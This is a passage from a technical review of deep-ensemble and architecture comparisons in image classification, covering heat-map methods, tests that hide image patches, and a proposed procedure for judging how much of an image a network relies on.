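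Allen-Zhu and Li then distilled the ensemble ten times from different random starts. The distilled networks averaged 78.9% accuracy, and combining them raised it to only 80.4%. The smaller gain suggests that the distilled networks shared more features than the original ones did. So an ensemble may use more features than a network trained on plain labels, but have much less of an advantage over a single network trained to imitate it.

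### Using more features while depending less on each

Ensembles can also do better because averaging weakens the influence of irrelevant features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that different irrelevant features cause different errors when the data change, so combining models that use different ones reduces the effect of each. Such an ensemble would respond to more of the image than any member does, but it would be more accurate because each irrelevant feature had less influence, without having any more useful evidence.

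In his bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) measured the influence of one misleading feature directly. He placed black handwritten digits on photographs from CIFAR-10. During training, each digit had its own set of background photographs, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. At test time, he swapped the sets between digits. A network that relied on the background would then name the digit that had been paired with that background in training.

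With eight backgrounds per digit, single networks followed the background on 26.9% of the test images, while ensembles of eight followed it on 16.3%. Ensembling also raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With only one or two backgrounds per digit, the shortcut was so easy to learn that single networks and ensembles both followed the background almost every time. With 32 or more, single networks were already over 91% accurate, and ensembling improved on that only slightly.

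The lower rate doesn't mean that the individual members used the background less. If each member follows the background on a different quarter of the images, the other members can outvote it every time. Hidayat notes that the rate describes only the averaged prediction. In this experiment, the ensemble's answers improved as they depended less on a large part of the image.

The benefit also depended on how he trained the networks. The largest gain was 17.1 percentage points when training minimised the squared error of the probabilities, but only 5.3 with the more common cross-entropy loss. In another test, with 16 backgrounds per digit, a single larger network was 25.4 points more accurate than an ensemble of two smaller ones with about the same total number of weights. So an ensemble that is more accurate than one of its members isn't necessarily more accurate than a larger single network.

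### Training members to have different heat maps

If different heat maps meant complementary evidence, training members to have more different maps should make the ensemble better. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, tried this with ensembles of five networks. They trained the members together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda\,\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<l}\cos(S_m,S_l),$$

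where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is member $m$'s ordinary training loss, $S_m$ is its Grad-CAM map, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two maps and $\lambda$ sets how much the similarity counts. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so the similarity is lowest when two maps don't overlap at all.

The maps did become more different, but accuracy hardly changed. The table also gives the correlation between members' predictions and the AUC for telling images of the familiar kind from images in very different datasets:

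| Measure and dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Trained for different maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 96.07% | 96.08% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 80.95% | 81.33% |
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 75.16% | 75.20% |
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.589 | 0.593 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.629 | 0.614 |
| Correlation, ImageNet | 0.937 | 0.938 |
| AUC for unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| AUC for unfamiliar images, CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.824 |
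| AUC for unfamiliar images, ImageNet | 0.827 | 0.860 |

The extra training helped most clearly with recognising unfamiliar images, but it did not make the members' predictions less correlated on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Networks can therefore have more varied heat maps without giving more varied answers. To find out whether the networks had come to rely on different regions, researchers would have to hide the regions that each map marks and compare the effects on all five members.

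Dereka and colleagues chose this approach because, in ordinary ensembles, members with more similar maps usually agreed more often. This correlation doesn't show that similar maps cause agreement. A clear picture of a single object could lead to both, since the networks would probably all respond to that object and give it the same label.

In *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022) tried to protect ensembles against attackers who make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer. An attacker can use a network's gradient to choose the change. If the members' gradients point in different directions, a change that fools one member is less likely to fool the rest. Bogun et al. therefore penalised similar gradient maps during training, and attacks on one member transferred less often to the others.

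Members can differ in this way while using the same parts of the image. The maps in this method keep their signs, so (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of −1, although both mark the same two pixels. The maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which mark separate pixels, have a similarity of 0. The training rule scores lower similarity as better, so two members that respond in opposite ways to the same pixels would score better than two that respond to separate pixels.

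### An ensemble that did not improve on its best member

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based diagnosis of temporomandibular joint osteoarthritis using whole-body bone scans*, looked for arthritis of the jaw joint in scans of 1,943 patients. They compared several versions of the VGG16 network, including a fine-tuned one, which they adapted from an existing network, and a smaller one called VGG16-Lite, which they trained from scratch. On scans of the head and neck, VGG16-Lite had an AUC of 0.9018 and the fine-tuned network 0.8804. Their ensemble had an AUC of 0.9012, so adding the weaker network brought no benefit. (One passage in the paper attributes the 0.9018 to the fine-tuned network, but the detailed results give it to VGG16-Lite.)

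On the head scans, 92.86% of the values in the fine-tuned network's last convolutional layer were zero, compared with 46.80% in VGG16-Lite's. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that VGG16-Lite used a broader range of features of the joint. Yet its Grad-CAM maps marked a smaller area than the fine-tuned network's, so a reader who judged by the width of the maps would have concluded the opposite.

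On body scans that left out the head and neck, the two networks had similar activity, and Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between their outputs. They consider this similarity a reason to combine the networks, whereas the studies of cervical cells and lung scans gave differences between members as the reason. The ensemble's AUC was 0.6563, compared with 0.6537 for the fine-tuned network and 0.5797 for VGG16-Lite, and no ensemble was significantly better than the individual networks. The two networks' internal activity looked different in one task and similar in the other, and combining them brought no clear gain in either.

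## Comparing explanations across architectures

Many ensembles, including those for cervical cells and lung scans, combine networks with different architectures. Comparing the networks' heat maps then means comparing architectures, which can make a map look wide or narrow for reasons unrelated to how much of the image the network relies on.

### The grid, the layer and what each cell depends on

The size of Grad-CAM's grid varies between architectures. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, has 7 by 7 cells of 32 by 32 pixels each. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, divides the same image into 14 by 14 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If one cell near the middle of each grid has a value of 1 and all the others are 0, the area above 15% of the maximum after bilinear interpolation is about 2.3 cells. That is 4.6% of the image for ResNet-50 but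 only 1.2% for ViT-B/16.

How researchers enlarge the grid also matters. *FeatUp* (2024) points out that class activation maps can't resolve small objects because the grid is so coarse. Its method sharpens a trained transformer's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before drawing the map. This makes the map more precise without changing the network.

Some architectures have no obvious layer to draw an attention map from. In a DenseNet, each layer adds a few channels to those from earlier layers, and the classifier receives them all. The last convolutional layer of DenseNet161 produces 48 of the 2,208 final channels, while the normalisation layer after it outputs all of them. *CASE* (2025) drew maps of a DenseNet from both kinds of layer and found that their quality depended on which was used.

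Cells also differ in how much of the image affects them. In a convolutional network, the area affecting each cell grows from layer to layer as the filters combine neighbouring values. In a transformer such as ViT-B/16, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onward. Swin, another transformer, limits each patch to a small window and shifts the windows between layers. When a wider area affects a cell, its position is a weaker guide to which pixels mattered.

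In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of them, EfficientViT-B2, uses a form of attention that needs less computation than standard attention but still lets every position draw on the whole image. The highest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside a box around the object for only 55% of the images, compared with 98% for ResNet-50 and 100% for a Swin network. A random point would fall inside the box for about 61%.

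They link this failure to the last grid, where activity varied less from cell to cell in EfficientViT than in Swin. Over 20 images, the standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.29 in EfficientViT and 0.56 in Swin. The networks also differ in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of capacity. Even so, a bright patch on an EfficientViT map is much weaker evidence of the object's location than the same patch on a ResNet-50 map.

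### Averaged gradients

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid, which alters the maps of some architectures but not others. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell's activity by the gradient at that same cell and then adds up the channels:

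$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

For the husky example used earlier to explain Grad-CAM, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.2&-1.6\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}3.2&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.125&0.1875\end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM's final values for the same network and image were 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2, Grad-CAM's map covers three of the four cells and HiResCAM's covers one.

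If a network has a single fully connected layer after the grid (one weighted sum of all the cells for each class), the HiResCAM values before negative values are removed add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant, and each value is exactly what its cell contributes. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this for these networks. The guarantee applies only to cells of the grid, so HiResCAM doesn't show which pixels produced a cell's activity.

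To test whether averaging gradients makes maps look larger, Draelos and Carin showed people 250 pairs of maps from a modified ResNet-34, with five people judging each pair. People chose Grad-CAM's map as the bigger one more often than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 kinds of object, including dogs (71% to 14%). For potted plants, they chose HiResCAM's more often (68% to 22%). In one example, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture that the network had used. Averaging the gradients therefore usually widens a map but can also hide regions that the network used.

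Draelos and Carin had to modify their networks for this experiment because ordinary ResNets and DenseNets end with global average pooling, which makes the two methods' maps identical. In a comparison between a ResNet and a VGG network, gradient averaging could therefore widen the VGG map while leaving the ResNet map unchanged, and a reader might mistakenly attribute the difference to what the networks had learned.

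Transformers need a further adjustment. The final stage of ViT-B/16 uses only the class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from the patches. The logit's gradient with respect to the patches in the last grid is therefore zero, and an ordinary Grad-CAM map would be blank. Nishankar and colleagues used the values entering the last block of layers, where the patches can still affect the class token, and arranged them in a 14 by 14 grid. There, the class token may draw heavily on some patches and hardly at all on others. Grad-CAM averages out these differences, which it doesn't do for a ResNet.

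Because of such differences, a method's performance on one architecture is weak evidence of how well it will do on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by how often the map's highest point fell on the object. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged only 0.35, and for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

### Maps of malaria parasites

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) shows how much the apparent spread of a network's map can depend on the method. Kanamugire and Djoumessi trained four networks to recognise malaria-infected blood cells under a microscope. The networks' accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 96.3%, with no statistically significant differences. Averaging their logits raised accuracy to 97.2%.

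For one infected cell, they drew maps of the three convolutional networks with four methods. One of these, Score-CAM, weights each channel by the class score when only the regions active in that channel are visible. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM gave similar maps for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and both networks appeared to concentrate on the centre of the image, where the parasite was. But with integrated gradients and SHAP, ResNet-18's map was noisy and spread across the image, while EfficientNet-B0's was still concentrated on the parasite.

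ResNet-18 had the same weights and saw the same cell each time, so the region it relied on can't have been narrow for two methods and wide for the other two. Kanamugire and Djoumessi nevertheless take the broad maps as a sign that the smaller networks learn "more spatially compact" representations. It is equally plausible that ResNet-18's gradients are noisier, since both methods that gave broad maps add up pixel-level gradients. Hiding everything outside the parasite from each network would help decide between these explanations. If ResNet-18 relied on the surrounding area, its confidence should fall more than EfficientNet-B0's.

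Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which agreed here, don't always give equally wide maps either. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) write in *Fusion-CAM* that Grad-CAM marks only the most distinctive parts of an object, while Score-CAM covers more of it. They treat this as a difference between the methods and combine the two maps from a single network.

### Counting sufficient sets of patches

Jiang and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing architectures mainly on their responses to partly hidden images. They used the first 5,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and divided each into a 7 by 7 grid. For every network, they searched for sufficient subsets, which are sets of grid cells that preserve at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image. They filled the remaining cells with a blurred copy of the image. They used beam search, keeping the five most promising combinations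 at each step, so they found several subsets per image but not necessarily all of them.

They then removed patches from each subset one at a time and continued from every result that kept at least half of the original confidence. They call the combinations found in this way sub-explanations, or partial explanations. A compositional model should have many of them and a disjunctive model few. The averages per image for some of the networks were:

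| Network | Sufficient subsets | Patches in each | Partial explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training (C2) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and DeiT-S is a small transformer. The distilled version of DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network. As a result, it needed fewer patches than the ordinary version and had a fifth as many partial explanations, close to the numbers for convolutional networks. So what a network learns from can matter as much as whether it is a transformer.

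The networks differed far more in how their confidence fell than in how much of the image they needed. Swin-T's average sufficient subset covered 16% of the image and ResNet50's covered 15%, but Swin-T had 24 times as many partial explanations. Heat maps that correctly marked one sufficient subset for each network would be almost equally wide, so they would not show this difference.

The subset sizes also depend on how the model was trained and what fills the gaps in the image. Three versions of ResNet50 trained with newer methods needed 5.9 to 6.4 patches, compared with 7.28 for the original. This was a larger difference than replacing ResNet50 with Swin-T made. When Jiang and colleagues filled the gaps with grey instead of a blurred image, Swin-T's average fell to 6.99 patches and ResNet50's rose to 7.65, which reversed their order. Swin-T still had more partial explanations, but only about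 six times as many (1,374 against 234).

### The effect of normalisation

The number of partial explanations depends partly on the size of the subsets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of six has 62, so a network with larger sufficient subsets has more chances to score well. Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one feature at a time to find out what else caused the differences.

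They first reduced the area that each unit sees, by giving ConvNeXt-T smaller filters and Swin-T smaller windows in its early stages. This lowered the number of partial explanations by about 40% in both. They then replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Both procedures keep the values inside a network in a convenient range. Layer normalisation adjusts the channels together for each image, while batch normalisation adjusts each channel separately, using its average and spread over many images. The change reduced the number of partial explanations by a further 78% or so in each network:

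| Version, with partial explanations per image | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller filters or windows | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Also batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |
| Group normalisation instead | 7,477 | 7,039 |

Group normalisation, which adjusts the channels in groups, had the opposite effect to batch normalisation. Accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.1% throughout.

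The ConvNeXt result can't be due to a change in the average number or size of the sufficient subsets. With smaller filters, the network averaged 9.31 subsets per image under both layer and batch normalisation, and the subsets averaged 6.56 and 6.50 patches respectively. The only clear difference was in how confidence fell when patches were hidden. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction. They found that the strongest channels stood out more in the networks with batch normalisation. If one patch is responsible for such a channel's activity, hiding that patch removes much of the confidence at once.

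These counts use uncalibrated confidence, as the comparison of ensembles on CIFAR-10 did, so part of the difference may come from how the networks assign confidence rather than how they combine parts of the image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that compositional networks may be harder to fool and easier to calibrate, but say they lack the evidence to decide.

### Testing one network with another's heat map

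Two networks may need the same number of patches but different ones. To compare their choices, Jiang and colleagues used cross-testing, in which one network's heat map determines which parts of an image another network sees. They made the maps with iGOS++, which searches for the small regions that most affect the output. Starting from a blurred image, they revealed the highest-valued regions first and recorded the second network's confidence, as in an insertion test. They then adjusted the score $s$ for the second network's usual confidence:

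$$\bar s=\frac{s-b}{t-b},$$

where $t$ is its average confidence in the original images and $b$ its average confidence in completely blurred ones. For example, a network with $t=0.8$, $b=0.05$ and a score of 0.65 gets an adjusted score of 0.8. The results for four networks were:

| Source of the heat map | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
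| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| ResNet50 | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.651 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 |
| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 |

ConvNeXt-T did fairly well when given the regions from VGG19's maps (0.823), but VGG19 did much worse when given those from ConvNeXt-T's (0.651). Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use.

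Even if newer networks cope better with incomplete images, whichever regions they see, that can't fully explain the results, because Swin-T also scored higher with VGG19's maps (0.824) than with ConvNeXt-T's (0.749). The quality of the maps may also play a part. In a repeat of the experiment with Score-CAM, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.752 with VGG19's maps and 0.632 with its own. A good explanation of ConvNeXt-T should identify what it uses at least as well as an explanation of a different network does, so Score-CAM apparently works less well on ConvNeXt-T. With iGOS++, each network scored highest on its own maps, which makes those results more trustworthy.

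Retrained copies of the same network provide a baseline for comparing architectures. When Jiang and colleagues trained Swin-T from three random starts and tested the copies on each other's maps, the average score was 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.052. Swin-T's score of 0.824 with VGG19's maps is within one standard deviation of that average. This result therefore doesn't show that Swin-T and VGG19, which have very different architectures, differ more in the regions they use than two copies of Swin-T do.

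Jiang and colleagues expected that networks using different features would make a good ensemble, and they tested this briefly. Averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T (82.1% accurate), Swin-T (81.2%) and ResNet50-C2 (80.0%) gave 82.9% accuracy. The improvement fits their explanation, but three separately trained ConvNeXt-T networks might have improved just as much by averaging out random errors. They didn't search for the ensemble's sufficient subsets, so it is unknown whether the ensemble needed more of the image than its members did.

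### Similar predictions from different maps

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study of AI-generated images, retrained versions of the same network had similar Grad-CAM maps. To compare architectures, the researchers averaged the maps from each network's ten versions and correlated these averages image by image. The correlations were low to moderate, even between networks that predicted people's ratings about equally well. For example, the predictions of Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 correlated with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.63, but the two networks' maps agreed much less with each other than maps from different versions of either network did. Agreement also varied widely from image to image. The two VGG networks' maps differed most from the others, which fits the finding that these networks tracked image quality rather than authenticity.

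Some of these differences may come from how the maps were made. With 224-pixel images, the layers that Re Depaolini and Hasson chose have 14 by 14 cells in the VGG networks and 7 by 7 in ResNet152. For DenseNet161, they used the last convolutional layer with its 48 channels, which may partly explain why its versions agreed less than those of most other networks. Versions of the same architecture also agreed closely partly because only the final layers were retrained, so they could differ only in how they weighted the same channels.

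The researchers also made maps without using any internal layer. They blacked out squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, centred on every pixel in turn, and averaged the falls in the predicted rating. Maps from different architectures had correlations close to zero, except for those from the two VGG networks (0.35). This might mean that the networks used different details, or only that effects measured pixel by pixel are noisy. Comparing maps from several versions of one network would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation.

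The researchers mapped the ensemble with the same masking, which took about nine million runs per image. They report that these maps seem to separate the parts of a picture that raise its predicted authenticity from those that lower it, but they judged this from a small sample and did not measure the maps' width. LIME, a substitute that needs less computation, predicted the ensemble's response to hidden segments reasonably well. Its maps correlated with the masking maps at only 0.5 to 0.6, however, so even a single ensemble's map depends considerably on the method.

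Agreement between architectures may also depend on the kind of image. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compared a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Mamba network, which processes image patches as a sequence, carrying information from each to the next. On photographs of faces, the Mamba network's maps had a correlation of about −0.11 with another network's, so they tended slightly to mark regions that the other network's maps left out. A comparison using only one kind of image could miss such a result.

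### A procedure for comparing networks and ensembles

These studies suggest a way to test whether one network relies on more of an image than another. The test works equally well for comparing an ensemble with its members.

1. Use the same method, output and grid for every model. Researchers should explain the logit of one agreed class and hide the same patches from each model, because internal layers differ in size and position. Averaging maps from several methods doesn't avoid the need to choose a good one. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, combined ten methods in this way for a ResNet-18. In a test that hid the highest-ranked patches of ImageNet photographs, the average scored 0.37 and the best single method 0.34, where lower is better.

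2. Keep the raw values and report them alongside the rescaled map, because rescaling hides how strongly each model responds. Researchers should also give the width at several thresholds, since one model may have the wider map at 0.3 and the narrower one at 0.6.

3. Train several copies of each model from different random starts, and retrain all of their layers. The differences between copies show how large a difference between architectures has to be before it means anything. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, three copies of Swin-T needed 8.20 patches on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and three copies of a ResNet50 needed 5.99, with a standard deviation of 0.13. That gap is far larger than the variation between copies. DeiT-S needed 8.01 patches with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the same data show no clear difference between it and Swin-T. For an ensemble, researchers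 need several separately trained ensembles.

4. Match the models' confidence, because the scale of the logits affects how many patches a model seems to need. Researchers can calibrate each model, including the ensemble as a whole, and compare images on which the models are about equally confident. They can then repeat the analysis with the rule that requires only the same top label.

5. Hide regions from each model and measure its own response. An ensemble's map should come from the combined output, because its members' effects may cancel. Researchers should look for sufficient subsets as well as hiding single patches, since a disjunctive model may not react to the loss of any one patch. They should also repeat the test with a different filler, which was enough to reverse the order of Swin-T and ResNet50. Cross-testing can then show whether the models depend on the same regions.

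6. Compare the models over a whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues note that any of their networks can behave in any of these ways on a particular image, so a single striking picture proves very little. For each image, researchers can subtract one model's result from the other's and average the differences. With 1,000 images, an average difference of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 points. This interval covers only the choice of images. Using more images does not replace training more copies, because one unusual copy could produce the same difference on every image.

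7. Add controls for the explanation method and for the make-up of the ensemble. The width controls described earlier show how far a map widens when an ensemble has no extra evidence to use. Maps of untrained networks show how much of the width comes from the architecture. If an ensemble mixes architectures, researchers should also test one with the same number of members but only one architecture. If both rely on equally large parts of the image, the mixture of architectures isn't the reason. All of the networks should have the same training data and methods, since newer training alone changed ResNet50's result by about one patch.

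If an ensemble still needs more patches than its members after all these steps, researchers can say that it relies on more of the image under the conditions they tested. To show that it weighs more independent factors, they would need the tests of cues and errors described earlier.

### Rewriting a caption

Authors can avoid many of these problems by claiming less for a single map. Besides the convolutional networks, Kanamugire and Djoumessi made a Grad-CAM map for ViT-B/16. It was concentrated on the chromatin dot, a small dark spot inside the parasite. They conclude that the transformer "captures highly discriminative fine-grained morphological features", and contrast this with the more diffuse maps typical of convolutional networks. Yet they left the transformer out of their main analysis of explanations because the methods were designed for convolutional networks. A caption limited to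 what they showed could read:

When Grad-CAM is adapted to the transformer ViT-B/16, its map for an infected blood cell has the highest values on the parasite's chromatin dot. The transformer has a grid of 14 by 14 patches, while the last layers of the convolutional networks have 7 by 7 cells, so the widths of their maps are not directly comparable. The researchers hid patches from the convolutional networks but not from the transformer, so it is not known whether the transformer's answer depends on the dot.
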